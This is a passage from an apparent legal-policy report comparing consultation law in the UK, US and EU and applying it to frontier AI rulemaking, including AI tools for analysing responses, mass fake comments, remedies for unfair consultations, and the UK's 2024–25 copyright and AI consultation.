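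The summary accurately reported how many people objected. A minister learns nothing new from hearing that campaigners oppose fracking because of climate change, but if he hears that later measurements contradict the data behind his policy, he has to decide whether the policy is still justified.

The court quashed the paragraph, and Brokenshire (2019), then housing secretary, confirmed to Parliament that the rest of the framework was unaffected. According to DrillOrDrop's *Court rules against new government consultation on fracking policy* (2019), the judge did not order a new consultation, so the government did not have to respond to the evidence.

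### What the decision-maker has to know

Ministers do not have to read every response themselves. In a 1986 case about Aboriginal land claims, which English judges have since relied on, an Australian judge held that officials may analyse and condense the material. But the minister must still know the "salient facts", those so important that nobody could properly consider the matter without them. If officials leave one out, a court can find the decision unlawful even though the minister did not know the fact.

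In a later case brought by health-food shops, the government argued that a minister takes into account whatever the advising officials know. Stephen Sedley, who originated the Gunning principles and was by then an appeal judge, rejected the argument. He called it "the law according to Sir Humphrey Appleby", after the wily civil servant in the television comedy *Yes Minister*, and said it would mean that "the person with knowledge decides nothing" while someone without knowledge takes the decision.

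Challengers usually win on this ground by identifying one argument that the decision-maker did not properly consider. In a 2018 case, London's policing authority had decided to close Wimbledon police station. The Liberal Democrats in Merton, the local borough, had proposed waiting until someone had evaluated the effect of new technology. The summary of responses omitted this proposal, and the court could not be satisfied that the deputy mayor had read the original response. It ruled against the authority even though she had considered other alternatives at her meeting. In 2013 the High Court also ruled against the government over compensation for people living near the HS2 railway, because the government had "just brushed aside" a campaign group's detailed response.

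Staff at the Frontier Model Office should therefore brief the board on every distinct alternative and every serious challenge to the evidence, not only the most popular opinions. They should give their own view of each and link to the original response.

### The American duty to answer

In the United States, section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to consider the relevant comments and publish a concise statement of the rule's basis and purpose. Courts read this as a duty to answer significant comments in writing. In 1977 the D.C. Circuit said that a comment is significant if it raises a relevant point that, if correct, would require a change to the proposal. An agency needs to give only a short answer to comments that oppose a rule without giving reasons, even if there are many of them.

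The US Supreme Court's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024) concerned whether the EPA had answered such a comment. Ozone pollution drifts across state borders, so after the agency tightened its ozone standard in 2015, states had to submit plans that would, among other things, limit the harm to downwind states. In 2022 the EPA proposed to reject the plans of 23 states and replace them with a single federal plan. It chose the pollution controls by estimating each one's cost per ton of nitrogen oxides and its effect on air quality downwind. It stopped at the "knee in the curve", the point beyond which extra spending would achieve very little.

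Several commenters thought the rejections were unlawful. Two industry groups added that the agency would have to redo its assessment if it treated some states differently. The EPA's final rule included a severability clause, under which the plan would still apply to the remaining states if some dropped out. Courts then suspended the rejections for 12 states, which accounted for more than 70% of the emissions the plan was meant to address.

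Five justices blocked the plan while the litigation continued, because they thought the challengers were likely to win. The EPA had not explained why controls chosen for 23 states would still be cost-effective for far fewer. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the agency's clause showed it knew about the problem, but that "awareness is not itself an explanation". At the hearing, the government's lawyer could not say for certain that the analysis would give the same result for a single state.

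Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the four dissenters, thought the majority had read its own objection into the comments. The key passage was one sentence in a complaint that the EPA had drafted the federal plan before finally rejecting the states' plans, and the EPA had answered that complaint. She also found strong signs that the EPA had based the limits on nationwide data for each industry, so the number of states in the plan did not affect them. The EPA said this in April 2024, but that was about ten months after it issued the rule, and the Clean Air Act barred the Court from relying on later explanations.

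Barrett's reading of the comments is more persuasive, and Yale Journal on Regulation's *Ohio v. EPA and the Future of APA Arbitrariness Review* leans the same way, but an agency still has to plan for the majority's approach. Suppose a regulator sets testing fees for frontier models assuming that ten developers will share the cost, and one commenter mentions in passing that some may leave the market. The regulator should explain what happens to the fee if only four remain. Merely stating that the rule will continue to apply would repeat the EPA's mistake.

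British courts look for evidence that the decision-maker considered a point raised in consultation, which may be in an internal briefing. American courts look for the agency's answer in the published record, so an agency that considered the point carefully can still lose if it wrote little about it there.

### When a changed proposal needs another round

English courts rarely require a new consultation when a public body changes its proposal, because officials would otherwise have a reason not to make changes. In a 2002 case about hospital services in east Kent, the High Court held that a new consultation is required only if there is a "fundamental difference" between the proposal people saw and the one the body now wants to adopt.

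New evidence can also require a further consultation. In 2014 the justice ministry decided how many criminal legal aid contracts to offer, relying on two reports from consultants that it received after its consultation had closed. The High Court held that it was unfair not to let solicitors comment on the reports, and the ministry then consulted again for three weeks.

In the US, the final rule must be a logical outgrowth of the proposal, which means that people could reasonably have foreseen it. The Supreme Court applied this test in 2007 in a case about Evelyn Coke, who cared for elderly people in their homes for a Long Island agency. Federal law exempts "companionship services" from minimum wage and overtime rules. In 1974 the Labor Department proposed to leave many agency employees outside the exemption, but its final rule included them. Certpool's docket for *Long Island Care at Home,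 Ltd. v. Evelyn Coke* records a unanimous decision against her, written by Justice Stephen Breyer. He reasoned that people could have foreseen the result because the proposal showed that the department was considering the question and might either adopt the proposal or withdraw it.

The Agriculture Department failed the test in a 1985 federal appeals court case. It had proposed changes to a food programme for mothers and young children, discussing the sugar in cereals and juice but keeping flavoured milk, which the programme already allowed. After 78 commenters urged the department to remove flavoured milk, it did so in the final rule, and chocolate manufacturers sued. The court held that they had no warning that flavoured milk might be removed. The 78 comments did not count as warning, because the warning has to come from the agency.

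Both departments had reversed their proposals. The Labor Department had told readers that it was deciding how to treat agency employees, but nothing in the Agriculture Department's notice suggested that it was reconsidering milk. A regulator can stay free to change its proposal by listing the questions it has not settled.

The two tests would probably apply to the Office's 72-hour incident rule as follows. The consultation paper discussed deadlines of 24 hours and 15 days, and covered only companies.

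| Change after the consultation | New consultation in the UK? | New comment round in the US? |
|---|---|---|
| The deadline becomes 48 hours | No | No |
| Developers send a short notice within 72 hours and a full report within 30 days | No | No |
| The rule now covers university laboratories | Probably, at least for universities | Probably |
| Developers must also suspend a model while they investigate | Yes | Yes |
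| A study received after the deadline becomes the main reason for the rule | Probably, on the study | Probably, on the study |

### Summaries in the European Union

The European Commission normally publishes the responses it receives, followed by a short factual summary. When it adopts a proposal, it adds a synopsis report that covers all its consultation work on the subject and explains how it used the results. Anyone can therefore compare the original responses with the Commission's account of them. This is harder in the UK, where departments often publish only their own summary.

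Synopsis reports tend to describe opinion by category, for example that most business associations preferred one option while most charities preferred another. A developer that submitted a calculation may find that the report doesn't mention it. The EU courts require institutions to give reasons for legislation, but for general measures it is enough to describe the overall situation and the aims, and the Commission need not answer individual objections. No one has to consult again when the European Parliament and the Council rewrite a proposal. In 2016 the two agreed to assess the impact of their own substantial amendments, but only when they think it appropriate and necessary.

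The standard is higher for some environmental decisions. The Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public participation that binds the EU and the UK, requires authorities to take "due account" of what the public tells them. Its official guide advises that an authority should be able to show why it rejected a particular comment on substantive grounds. Stephenson's barrister relied on the guide, but Dove did not need it to decide the case. The convention does not cover rules on AI models.

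### Mass comments and invented people

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. It received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that produced about 8.5 million in favour of repeal, mostly by using real people's names without their consent. A 19-year-old student had filed more than 7.7 million opposing repeal under invented names.

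The commission repealed the rules and explained that it had not relied on comments without substance. That was a sensible answer legally, because false comments cannot change a decision that does not depend on the number of comments. They can still make useful responses harder to find and mislead officials and journalists about public opinion, and they wrong the people whose names appear on them.

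Those comments were mostly templates with small variations, which software can spot. In 2019 a Harvard student, Max Weiss, used an early language model to write 1,001 different comments on a plan to change Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of the comments the federal government received on the plan. People did no better than guessing when they tried to tell them from human comments. Weiss asked officials to disregard the comments he had generated. Today's models write far better, and anyone can use them.

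An organiser shouldn't reject a response because a machine wrote it. A small charity may use a chatbot to turn its experience into a clear submission, and who drafted an argument doesn't affect whether it is correct. It is wrong, however, to submit a response under a false identity. In 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended that agencies consider using software to group identical comments and let people report the misuse of their names.

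*Ohio* makes the problem harder. An opponent of an AI rule could generate several hundred different technical objections overnight, and the agency would have to answer each one that might matter. Finding the objections that need answers will be hard without software.

### Consult and the Canadian survey

The UK government already has such software, a tool called Consult. It suggests a list of themes for each question, and the policy team can edit the list. A language model then assigns themes to every response, and officials see the totals in a dashboard from which they can open the original responses. The government runs about 600 consultations a year and plans to use Consult on large ones without officials reviewing every response.

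The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes the main test of Consult, which the team that built it ran on a consultation about disability benefits. In the test, 125 people checked 87,738 answers. Two reviewers worked separately on each of 17,000 answers and agreed exactly on only 65% of them. For the other 70,738, one reviewer checked Consult's choices and left them unchanged 73% of the time.

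The team also calculated F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when the tool misses a theme or adds a wrong one. If a reviewer finds two themes in an answer and Consult finds only one of them, everything it found is right (1.0) but it found only half of the themes (0.5), so its score is 2 ÷ (1/1.0 + 1/0.5), or about 0.67. Consult averaged 0.816 against one reviewer, while pairs of reviewers averaged 0.710 against each other. Consult's accuracy was almost the same for disabled and non-disabled respondents.

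The comparison is biased towards Consult because each reviewer saw the themes it had picked and could change them. Two people who separately edit the same draft will usually differ from each other more than either differs from the draft, so even a mediocre tool could have agreed with the reviewers more than they agreed with each other. Reviewers also spent a median of only 19 seconds per answer. A fairer test would compare Consult with people who had not seen its choices.

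Some of the other results matter more for the law:

- **Omissions.** Reviewers added 19,047 themes that Consult had missed and removed 6,498 that it had wrongly applied. The legal danger also lies in what a summary leaves out.
- **Answers that fitted no theme.** Reviewers marked 4.5% of answers "none of the above", which is about 3,200 answers.
- **Rare themes.** Consult's errors barely changed the ranking of common themes, but the team left out of that test any theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of answers.
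- **Campaign responses.** On answers sent through a campaign website, Consult scored only 0.46 and 0.42 against the two reviewers, who scored 0.48 against each other. In the next round it scored 0.86, and the team gives no reason for the jump.

The government's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* reports that in an earlier test on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, the score was 0.76 and reviewers left 60% of responses unchanged. Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation* gives a median review time of 23 seconds.

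Canada used AI more heavily and explained less. In October 2025 its industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, consulted for 30 days on a new AI strategy and received about 64,600 answers to 26 questions from more than 11,300 people. The department sorted the answers with four language models, from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to its report *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026). Staff checked the results at several stages and required at least 90% success in assigning answers to categories. The department also took some of the published report's wording directly from the models' output.

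BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* points out that the department did not explain how it defined success. Its 90% figure might mean that 90% of answers went into the right category, which would leave up to 6,500 in the wrong one, or only that 90% went into some category. The report gives little indication of how many people held each view, beyond phrases such as "many warned". The department published the full set of responses, so the journalists could run their own keyword count, described in BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*. When they asked how the AI classification had been weighted, the minister's office referred them to the summary and the data file.

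### Whether a machine summary can be conscientious

No court appears to have decided whether officials can meet the duty to consider responses by reading an AI summary, and official guidance does not settle the question. DSIT's *Consult*, the British government's transparency record for its AI tool of the same name, describes the tool's output as "an initial indication of the themes", to be followed by further analysis. In the US, the White House budget office has pressed agencies to adopt AI quickly, while the Administrative Conference suggests they consider being open about how they use it. The National Student Legal Defense Network, a legal advocacy group, sued the US Education Department in October 2025 to find out how much the department had used AI to review and answer comments.

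One argument for allowing software to summarise responses is that ministers already rely on summaries. The judges in the Wimbledon case asked whether the proposal had reached the deputy mayor, and their answer would have been the same whether a person or a program had compiled the summary. People also make mistakes. In *Stephenson*, a person left out the footnote, and a program that copied the whole text and flagged every response with a study attached would probably have caught it. Software could also save officials weeks of sorting, which they could spend on the difficult responses.

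Critics reply that nobody in the department may then know what the responses contain. English law treats the knowledge of civil servants as available to their minister, but no judge has extended that to software. *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026), a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, sets out the American version of the argument, including a reading of the Administrative Procedure Act that requires people to be substantively involved in making a rule. The memo also likens AI to predictive text on a phone. That comparison is a poor guide to current models, which can follow a long technical argument, but the legal point does not depend on it. A judge can ask an official why their briefing left out a response, whereas a model's later account of its own choice may not be accurate.

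A bigger difficulty is that tools such as Consult measure how common a theme is, while the courts ask whether an argument matters. The summary that failed in *Stephenson* listed themes and the rough share of people who raised each one, much as Consult does. An argument raised by only one group among 569 commenters would have a share of less than 0.2%, far below the 5% cut-off in the benefits test.

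English courts would probably accept a machine that groups and counts responses, but not one that selects which arguments the minister hears about with nobody checking the selection.

Consultations on frontier AI rarely receive enough responses to force that choice. The UK's consultation on copyright and AI drew about 11,500 responses, and the US request for ideas for its AI Action Plan drew just over 10,000. At ten minutes each, ten people could read 11,500 responses in under six weeks. If the Frontier Model Office received 9,400 responses and software identified 8,600 as copies of one campaign letter, one official could read the other 800 in about four weeks. Staff should also read the letter and check the copies for anything people had added. The Office could then use AI to search for arguments and evidence that its staff had missed. It could also publish the responses so that consultees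 could check the summary.

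## What follows when a consultation was unfair

A court may let a decision stand even if a consultee proves that the consultation was unfair. Much depends on how quickly the consultee went to court and whether a fair consultation could have changed the result.

### Bringing a claim in the UK

A claimant needs a "sufficient interest" in the matter. Judges have heard claims by campaign groups such as Greenpeace and Liberty, but a group has to show whom it represents. Local Government Lawyer's *Court of Appeal rejects challenge to housing licensing designations* describes a challenge by a company, Luton Landlords and Letting Agents, to a council's licensing scheme for rented homes. The company lost in early 2026 for lack of standing. It had filed no witness statement and given the court little information about itself. LandlordZONE reports that Lord Justice Lewis found it owned none of the houses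 concerned and "will not have to apply for any licences". A trade association that wanted to challenge a licensing scheme for frontier AI should therefore sue alongside a developer that needs a licence, or at least file evidence about its members.

The claimant must also act promptly, and in any event within three months of the date when the grounds for the claim arose. That date can fall before the consultation paper is published, as it did in *George Martin & Ors (R, on the Application of) v The Chancellor*, which the High Court decided in May 2026. The case concerned limits on inheritance tax relief for farms and family businesses. The government announced the limits on 30 October 2024 and promised a "technical consultation", which it published on 27 February 2025. Farmers sued that May, arguing that only the February paper revealed how little the government would consult on. The judges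 held that the October announcement had already made this clear, so the claim was months late. Industry groups had been writing to complain about it since November.

Judges are more forgiving of late claims when the public body caused the delay. In the Bromley adult education centre case, the council had not told any student of its decision before the three months ran out, and its letters referred to a consultation that never happened. The Court of Appeal allowed the claim, according to Solicitors Journal.

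### Whether the unfairness made a difference

Judges decide for themselves whether a consultation was fair, rather than only asking whether the organiser behaved reasonably. But the Legal Action Group advises that they usually look for something "clearly and radically wrong", the standard Mr Justice Sullivan applied in the Greenpeace case. Leaving out the analysis behind the main proposal would probably meet that standard, while a broken link that staff repaired the next day would not.

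A claimant who shows that a consultation was unfair can still lose under section 31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act 1981 if the unfairness made too little difference to the outcome. Courts used to refuse a remedy on this ground only if the decision would inevitably have been the same. Green and Rowlands (2026), in *Making a difference*, explain how Parliament relaxed that test for claims brought since 2015. A judge must now refuse a remedy if it is "highly likely" that the outcome for the claimant would not have been substantially different, unless there are reasons of exceptional public interest to grant one. A judge can also apply the test at the start and stop the claim from going ahead.

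This could have ended most consultation cases, since a minister can nearly always say that she would have done the same anyway. It has not, because judges are wary of guessing what a public body would have decided, which would draw them into judging the merits of the policy. Two cases from 2025 show what they look for:

- The Brecon Beacons park authority approved two farm developments before it had the required environmental assessments. Once finished, the assessments called for conditions materially identical to those the authority had already imposed. The permissions stood.
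- The Isle of Wight council approved 473 homes without publishing its agreement with the developer. Residents might have persuaded it to ask for a different financial contribution, and the court could not tell what would have happened. The council lost on this point.

The public body needs evidence. Green and Rowlands advise it to explain its decision-making fully in a witness statement, because judges do not want to piece it together from scattered documents. Jackson's *The “highly likely” test under s.31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act* discusses an immigration case in which the home secretary had filed no evidence of how she would have used a discretion she had failed to consider. The High Court still refused a remedy, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision.

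The Bromley appeal applied this reasoning to a complete failure to consult. The council argued that nothing students said could have saved their centre, and the High Court agreed. Lord Justice Dingemans pointed out that the council had already changed its plans, cutting a list of 20 surplus properties to 11 and switching from selling the centre's site to building affordable homes there. Students might have persuaded it to keep some classes on the site. He thought it possible, "perhaps probable", that the council would make the same decision again, but that was not enough.

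Regulations can survive a procedural failure too. In *Sophie Coulthard & Anor, R (on the application of) v Secretary of State* (2025), campaigners challenged the ban on XL Bully dogs. The government had not properly assessed the effects on disabled people and other protected groups before making the ban. It completed that assessment in May 2024, months after the ban took effect, and kept the ban as it was. The Court of Appeal left the regulations in force, even though they create criminal offences. A missing consultation would be harder to repair this way, because officials can redo their own analysis but can only guess what other people would have told them.

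### What a successful claimant gets

A judge can quash the decision, which removes it, or declare that the public body acted unlawfully, which leaves the decision in place. Since 2022, judges have also been able to delay the effect of a quashing order to give the body time to correct the problem. Unfair consultation does not in itself entitle anyone to compensation.

Courts usually quash unlawful regulations. In a 2008 case about the physical restraint of children in custody, the Court of Appeal reasoned that the public has to live by regulations until a court removes them, so correcting them matters more than correcting a single decision.

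Moseley won her case against Haringey but received only a declaration. The council tax scheme was by then near the end of its second year, and Haringey had to consult again only if it wanted to revise the scheme. The UK Supreme Court thought it disproportionate to order a new consultation on a scheme that the council might not want to change. Her lawyers had asked for the order "with apparently little enthusiasm". Other councils learned from the ruling what they had to tell residents, but it did not lower anyone's bill in Haringey.

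A second consultation may not change the policy. After Greenpeace won its court challenge in 2007, the UK government consulted again on nuclear power and in January 2008 backed new stations.

### When the result is an Act of Parliament

The farmers in *Martin* also failed because their complaint concerned a future Act. According to Talalay's *Farmers, tax relief, and the separation of powers* (2026), they relied on a 2010 case about MPs' expenses, in which the Supreme Court had read the protection for "proceedings in Parliament" narrowly. They argued that a consultation run by the tax authority was not one of these proceedings. The Speaker of the House of Commons replied that a ruling against the consultation would delay the bill if it came before the bill's introduction, and would cast a legal "shadow" over the bill if it came afterwards. The court agreed with the Speaker. 1COR's *David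 Manknell KC and Rajkiran Arhestey successful for the Speaker* (2026) adds that, in the court's view, a consultation gains this protection once the bill is before Parliament, even if it had none when it began.

The reasoning extends beyond taxes, since the "shadow" comes from a 2022 case against the home secretary. It seems to leave no good time to sue over consultation on a bill, because judges cannot strike down an Act once it has passed. They can declare an Act incompatible with human rights, but that concerns what the Act does and leaves it in force. Linklaters' *Private schools, human rights and parliamentary privilege* describes a failed claim of this kind against the Finance Act 2025, over VAT on private school fees.

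For a UK frontier AI law, the courts could therefore review only the consultation on regulations made under it.

### Setting aside a rule in the United States

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts set aside rules that an agency made without following required procedure. A challenger must first show that the rule itself causes them concrete harm. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that environmental groups could not sue over losing their chance to comment on small logging projects, because they had not shown that any particular project still threatened one of their members. This requirement favours developers over the public, because a company can easily show what a licence costs, while someone who thinks the rule is too weak has to prove harm from a model that may not exist yet.

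Challengers in the US usually have six years to sue, although some statutes allow only 60 days. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that the six years begin when the rule first injures the challenger. In that case, a North Dakota truck stop that opened in 2018 challenged a 2011 rule on debit card fees. An AI start-up could likewise challenge a rule made before the company existed.

Courts must also take account of whether an error was prejudicial, under what lawyers call the harmless error rule. The challenger normally has to show that it was. In *Little Sisters of the Poor*, the states argued that the departments had never published a document called a notice of proposed rulemaking. The Supreme Court found that the interim rules contained everything such a notice needs, so their title had harmed nobody.

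Skipping the comment period altogether is much harder to excuse. In a 2002 case about sugar growers, the D.C. Circuit held that the omission is not harmless if there is any uncertainty about its effect. Under this approach, an American judge could set a rule aside even when the same result was highly likely, which is when an English judge has to refuse a remedy.

Even when a challenger wins, a US court can send the rule back to the agency but leave it in force, after weighing how serious the error was against the disruption that removing the rule would cause. In 2011 the D.C. Circuit held that the Transportation Security Administration should have taken comments before making body scanners a main method of screening at airports. The court let the agency keep using the scanners, because removing them would have disrupted airport security, but told it to act promptly. The agency published its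 proposal in 2013 and its final rule in 2016, nearly five years after the ruling. An agency that had skipped comments on a frontier AI safety rule would probably ask the court to leave the rule in force too.

### Annulment and complaints in the European Union

Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the EU courts annul unlawful acts. Member states and the main EU institutions can sue over any law. A company or charity can challenge a law only if it is directly and individually concerned. The courts have read "individually" very strictly since 1963, when a German importer of clementines lost because anyone could import them. A frontier developer would probably lose too, because even if only five companies were training such models, others could start.

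The rule is looser for acts that are not legislation, such as a delegated act changing the AI Act's computing threshold. A developer can challenge such an act if it is directly concerned and the act takes effect without further measures. A developer fined by the Commission can also challenge the fine and argue that the act behind it was unlawful. The deadline for an annulment claim is two months, with short extensions.

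Even a member state, whose standing is not in doubt, may get little from a procedural complaint. In *Czech Republic v European Parliament and Council of the European Union* (2019), the Czech government asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to annul a directive that banned certain semi-automatic firearms. The Commission had proposed the directive in November 2015, days after the Paris attacks, without an impact assessment. The Czech government argued that legislators could not judge whether the ban was proportionate without one.

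The judges accepted that an assessment must, as a rule, take place when a proposal may have significant economic, environmental or social effects. But they held that omitting one did not make the law disproportionate if a particular situation required the omission and the legislators had enough other information. They reviewed that information, which included an evaluation of the old directive, nine further studies, and consultations with national authorities, dealers, marksmen and collectors. They said much less about why the Commission had needed to skip the assessment. The ruling therefore helps institutions that have collected plenty of evidence, whatever their reason for skipping a step. It does not settle what would happen if the Commission consulted nobody. In 1980 the Court annulled a regulation because the Council had not waited for the European Parliament's opinion, but it does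 not appear to have treated public consultation as equally essential.

The remaining option is to complain to the European Ombudsman, which any EU citizen, or any person or organisation based in the EU, can do without showing harm. They must normally complain within two years of learning the facts and after raising the matter with the institution. The Ombudsman can inspect files, question officials, find maladministration and recommend a remedy, but she cannot order anything. In November 2025 she found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared three sets of proposals that it called urgent. The Commission accepted some of her recommendations and remained vague about others, and the proposals were unaffected. She closed the cases in June 2026, promising to monitor the matter.

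### The routes compared

| | UK courts | US federal courts | EU courts | European Ombudsman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Challenger** | Anyone with a sufficient interest | Anyone whom the rule concretely harms | Member states and EU institutions; others only rarely for legislation | EU citizens, and people or bodies based in the EU |
| **Deadline** | Promptly, and within three months | Usually six years, sometimes 60 days | Two months, plus short extensions | Normally two years |
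| **Test** | Was the process unfair, and might a fair one have led to a different result? | Did the agency break the required procedure, and was the error harmful? | Did the institutions breach an essential procedure, or lack the information to judge proportionality? | Did the institution break the law, its own rules or good practice? |
| **Remedy** | Quashing, immediate or delayed, or a declaration | Setting the rule aside, or sending it back | Annulment | A finding and a recommendation |
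| **Effect on the rule** | Ends if quashed, stays after a declaration alone | Ends if set aside, stays if only sent back | Void, unless the court preserves some effects | None |

### A licensing rule with a hidden test

Suppose that in April 2028 the Frontier Model Office makes a rule, under powers from Parliament, that nobody may release a model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power without a licence. Staff based the threshold on 40 laboratory tests. They consulted for ten weeks but did not mention the tests. In May a developer whose model falls just above the threshold learns that six of the tests used faulty equipment.

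The developer has until early July to sue in the UK, and should not spend those weeks waiting for the Office to answer letters. It has standing because it needs a licence. The case resembles the legal aid dispute over the £33 million estimate, and a judge would probably find the consultation unfair. The Office would then have to show that it was highly likely to have chosen much the same threshold after a fair consultation. Repeating the six tests and getting the same results would help the Office. But if the developer could show that it would have challenged the whole method of testing, a judge could hardly predict what the Office would have decided. The most likely result is a quashing order, perhaps delayed by some months so that models do not go unlicensed while the Office consults again.

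A patients' charity that thinks the threshold is too high could bring the same claim, supported by evidence of its interest. It should consider carefully which remedy to seek, because an immediate quashing order would leave its patients with no licensing rule.

If a US agency had made the rule, the developer could sue as late as 2034 unless the governing statute set a shorter limit. It would have to explain what it would have said about the tests, and could easily do so by pointing to the faulty equipment. The agency might persuade the court to leave the rule in force while it took new comments. The charity would struggle to show concrete harm.

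In the EU, a new licensing requirement would need legislation, so the developer could not challenge it directly. A member state could sue within about two months, and the judges would ask whether the legislators had other good evidence for the threshold. The developer itself could wait until the authorities refused it a licence or fined it, and then argue that the law was invalid. The charity could complain to the Ombudsman, who might criticise the Commission for hiding the tests, but perhaps long after the law had taken effect.

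The Office would face different risks if it had made a different mistake:

| Mistake | Risk in the UK | Risk in the US |
|---|---|---|
| It skipped a consultation that the statute required | Very high, because it can seldom prove that nobody would have said anything useful | Very high, unless it had good cause |
| It closed the consultation after ten days | High if a group can show that it could not respond in time, lower if everyone affected sent full replies | High, unless the matter was urgent |
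| It overlooked one serious objection | High if the board never learned of it, low if the board's papers discuss it | High if the published explanation does not answer it |
| Its chief executive praised licensing in a speech beforehand | Low, without other evidence of a closed mind | Very low |

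## The UK consultations tested

The British government has run two consultations that bear on frontier AI. One, in 2023, covered its general approach to regulating AI, and the other, in 2024–25, covered the use of copyright works to train AI models. Ministers also promised in 2024 to consult on a bill for the developers of the most powerful models, but had not done so by early December 2026. No court appears to have ruled on any of the three, so any assessment of their lawfulness is a prediction based on cases about other subjects.

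### Four options for copyright

Frontier developers train their models on billions of texts, images and recordings, many of them under copyright. Copyright law therefore affects how much training costs and where companies do it. Developers and right holders (the authors, musicians, publishers and others who own copyright) disagree about whether training in Britain already requires a licence. The leading developers train elsewhere, and the government considers that British copyright law does not apply to copying done abroad.

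In 2022 the Conservative government announced that it would let anyone copy works for data mining, the automated analysis that AI training depends on, and that copyright holders would have no right to opt out. It dropped the plan in 2023 after the creative industries objected.

Labour reopened the question on 17 December 2024 and took responses until 25 February 2025. In the consultation paper, the Intellectual Property Office's *Copyright and AI* (2024), the government compared four options:

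| Option | What it would mean | The government's view |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Do nothing | The law stays disputed | Right holders would still struggle to get paid, and small AI firms would face the most legal risk |
| 1. Licensing in all cases | Developers need an express licence, and firms serving the UK cannot avoid this by training abroad | Britain would be less competitive than the EU and US, and might not get some of the most capable models |
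| 2. Broad exception | Developers can copy works without permission, for any purpose | Right holders would lose control and payment, and the change might conflict with international treaties |
| 3. Exception with an opt-out | Developers can copy works they have lawful access to, unless the right holder has reserved the rights, and must be open about their sources | Preferred, provided that the opt-out and the transparency rules work |

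No statute required the government to consult, but the fairness rules probably still applied. Unlike the disability survey in *Eveleigh*, this consultation put forward a specific proposal that would directly affect a defined group. Under option 3, right holders who did nothing would have lost the power to refuse the use of their works in AI training.

### Whether ministers had already decided

Baroness Kidron, a film director and independent peer who led the opposition to the plan in the House of Lords, called the consultation "fixed". Some of the paper's wording supports her. Officials wrote that they would use the responses to "shape how we implement our proposed approach", which implies that only the details were open. Ministers said in the foreword that the status quo could not continue. After the first few questions, officials asked about the details of option 3, such as the format in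 which right holders should reserve their rights.

Kidron's side could also point to an announcement on 13 January 2025, four weeks into the consultation. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, said the government would take forward all 50 recommendations in its AI Opportunities Action Plan. One was to reform the rules on data mining so that they were at least as competitive as the EU's, and option 3 closely resembled the EU's rules. A court would probably have read the announcement as a general endorsement of the plan, but the government was careless to make it while consulting the public on the same subject.

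Elsewhere in the paper, officials wrote that they had "not settled on the precise nature" of any intervention. They asked people which option they preferred and why, invited further views on doing nothing, and asked opponents of the exception to propose an alternative. The law allows a preference and forbids only a closed mind, for which the judge in the West Midlands policing case wanted "clear pointers". In that case, the awkward phrases about "delivering" the minister's policy were in internal papers. The copyright paper's awkward phrase was public, so it could have discouraged a songwriter from objecting to the exception, much as Haringey's letter discouraged residents from mentioning council tax. But Haringey never asked whether to make its cut, whereas the government asked directly about all four options, and thousands of people chose one it opposed.

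A judge would therefore probably have rejected a claim of predetermination. Officials could have avoided most of this argument by writing that responses would shape "whether and how" they went ahead.

No judicial review of the consultation appears to have reached a hearing. Threats of one are harder to trace, because claimants normally begin with a letter to the department, which neither side has to publish. A claim brought during the consultation would have been difficult because the government had not yet made a decision for a judge to quash. The government also expected to need legislation, so its lawyers could have argued, as they did over farmers' inheritance tax, that the court should not interfere in the preparation of a bill.

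### A confident paper with little evidence

The government informed consultees better than Haringey did in one respect, because it described each option it had rejected and gave its reasons. It also acknowledged weaknesses in its own choice. Many website owners rely on robots.txt, a file that tells automated crawlers which pages to avoid, and over half of news publishers were using it to block the main AI crawlers. Officials said that right holders could not use the file to protect a single work, or to admit a search engine while refusing AI training. They also noted that a work might carry a reservation of rights in one place while unmarked copies existed elsewhere, and asked what developers should do about those copies.

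The government promised not to introduce the copyright exception until there was a working opt-out, but it was asking people to judge the package before anyone had designed the opt-out, its most important part. A photographer could not tell from the paper whether she would be able to protect her pictures once other people had reposted them. That is acceptable at a formative stage, as long as the government consults again once it has a design.

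The economic case was weaker. Officials wrote that compulsory licensing was highly likely to make Britain significantly less competitive, but they gave no estimate of the investment at stake when they compared the options. They referred readers to a "summary assessment" for more detail, but left an unfilled placeholder where the reference should have been. A court would ignore that slip. The missing estimate mattered more, because the case against option 1, which most respondents went on to choose, depended on it.

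The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described the evidence on how copyright affects AI in the UK as "limited and uncertain". Ministers could not say how far reform would attract significant investment in AI development, what the UK would gain from that investment, or how a broad exception would affect the market for licences. On the same day, about 13 months after the consultation had closed, they published a full economic impact assessment, which the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required.

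This differs from the legal aid case, in which officials hid a £33 million estimate that had determined the policy. A department cannot disclose an analysis it has not done. The paper asked for economic evidence, which is one purpose of consulting early, but it presented a guess as a strong likelihood. A small publisher therefore had no figures to check and no warning that the government had few of its own. A court would probably not have called this "clearly and radically wrong", but it was still the most serious defect in the consultation. If ministers ever revive the exception, they should first let people comment on the assessment.

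### Ten weeks and 11,520 responses

The ten weeks included Christmas and New Year, so many organisations had about eight working weeks, roughly what the benefits department allowed in *Clifford*. Under the Cabinet Office's principles, departments should allow for holidays that fall within a consultation, for instance by extending the deadline or talking to the main interested groups beforehand. But a claim about time alone would probably have failed, because the creative industries had been arguing about data mining since 2022, trade bodies circulated template answers, and people could skip questions that did not concern them.

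The consultation reached some groups much better than others. Most of the 11,520 responses reflected the views of right holders and the creative industries, and a smaller number came from the technology sector. The government acknowledged that the AI users who replied might not represent all the sectors that use it. Hospitals, manufacturers and schools had an interest in whether capable models would be available in Britain, but few would have thought a copyright paper was meant for them. Officials also held meetings and technical working groups, which may have filled part of the gap.

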